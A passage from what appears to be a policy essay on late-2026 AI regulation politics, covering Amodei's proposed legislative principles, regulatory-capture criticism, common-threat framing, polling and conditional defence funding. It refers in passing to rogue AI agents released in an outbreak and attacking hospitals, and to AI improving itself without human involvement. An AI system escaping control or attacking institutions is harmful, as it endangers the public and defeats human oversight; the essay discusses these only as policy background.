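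Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He believes that researchers can learn this from current models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, democratic countries and their companies would agree on limits, and governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian states. He warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on.

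On November 30 he turned this into principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, an internal use or a training run.
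- Evaluators inside the companies would have roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would keep AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by making companies wait before a much more capable model could help build the next.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle is much stricter than the bill Anthropic had circulated weeks earlier, because it would let officials block a model through an administrative process. It also covers internal models, whereas Trump's June order on vetting covers models about to be released. If Congress passed all five principles, that would clearly count as restraint.

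VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found that Congress had passed no new laws and that there was no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. His proposals may have influenced voluntary measures. The White House accord included outside evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both given some access. Amodei and other executives could slow their own companies immediately, as Anthropic did for six weeks, but each worries about what competitors would do.

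#### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry gets rules that serve its interests. He argued that big labs could absorb the fixed costs of testing, while the rules wouldn't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

This depends on whom the law covers. Amodei's principles are for frontier models, so a start-up that adapts a small one would face little burden unless Congress defined "frontier" broadly. But a narrow definition would leave out the smaller models that anyone can download and alter. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about these too, and rogue agents might well run on one.

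Critics on the left want regulation, but they also distrust Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought it was foolish of Trump to say that no regulation was needed, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. The leaked bill supports these critics' suspicion better than it supports Sacks's, because those who opposed the bill said it would protect Anthropic from the government, whereas Sacks complains that Anthropic wants too much government.

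People can also tire of repeated warnings. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by late October, lawmakers and White House officials were treating AI leaders as a political liability. After an outbreak, people may listen to an executive who had warned of disaster for months, because the warnings were right. But if the agents came from the executive's own company, few people would want its advice on the law.

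### A threat to everyone

Advocates also try to present uncontrolled AI as a danger to every country, because fear of an enemy tends to favor a buildup. For example, the state legislators called the incidents a warning "to us all", and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

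Amodei also appeals to fear of a rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposes regulating American labs while keeping China from catching up by cutting off its access to chips, foreign data centers and stolen model weights. This is a shrewd argument for Americans because it offers restraint without giving up the lead. But it also makes his appeal for cooperation easier for China to dismiss, and politicians can adopt one half of the proposal without the other. By December the US government had tightened its chip controls again but had passed no law to slow American labs.

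No binding decision yet shows that describing AI as a common threat works. The September agreement between Trump and Xi to set up a warning channel comes closest, but it doesn't limit anyone's AI. The approach would also fail quickly if investigators found that a rival had released the agents on purpose, and advocates who had insisted there was no enemy would look naive.

#### What the polls can't tell politicians

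Many Americans already want AI to develop more slowly. The September polls found majorities in favor of a slowdown or a pause, and an AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults think AI is developing too fast. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that midterm voters had signaled they were "unhappy about AI".

None of this shows how many people would accept falling behind China. Someone who wants AI companies to slow down may assume that all labs will, and change their mind if told that Chinese labs would continue. People can also be unhappy about AI because of jobs or data centers, and want a different remedy. A pollster would have to ask separately about tests that put the country at no disadvantage, a pause that China joins, and a pause that lets China take the lead.

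A survey experiment could measure how framing affects support for pausing AI development and for funding military AI. Researchers would describe the same outbreak to everyone, but tell a random half that it threatened all countries and the other half that the first country to master AI would be safe. They would then compare the two groups' answers. Outside the experiment, a president would also face opponents who offered the other framing.

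### Defensive money with conditions

Advocates could also accept that frightened politicians will pay for defensive AI, and ask for limits in return. Amodei's position comes closest to this, since he expects AI to be among the best tools against careless or malicious AI and wants binding rules for the companies that build it. For example, Congress could buy defensive AI only from companies that give evaluators access, prove that they can contain their models, and wait before using a new model to build the next one.

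This might suit the politics of 2027. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and a spokesperson for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has said AI will be a top priority. Parthasarathy expects them to concentrate on national security and on AI that breaks into banks and governments, which are also the usual reasons for cyber defense spending. But Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, expects Trump to veto any AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A president would find it harder to veto limits on AI if they were in the same bill as money to fight rogue agents.

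Congress had not made this bargain by early December 2026, and it could easily go wrong. The conditions wouldn't bind companies without contracts. Officials in an emergency would ask for waivers, and the military might exempt its own models from the start. An agency can spend money within weeks, while rules on testing and training might take a year to write, so advocates could end up helping to fund a buildup in return for only a promise of limits. To avoid that, Congress would have to hold back part of the money until the limits were in force, which would be difficult to defend while the agents were still attacking hospitals.
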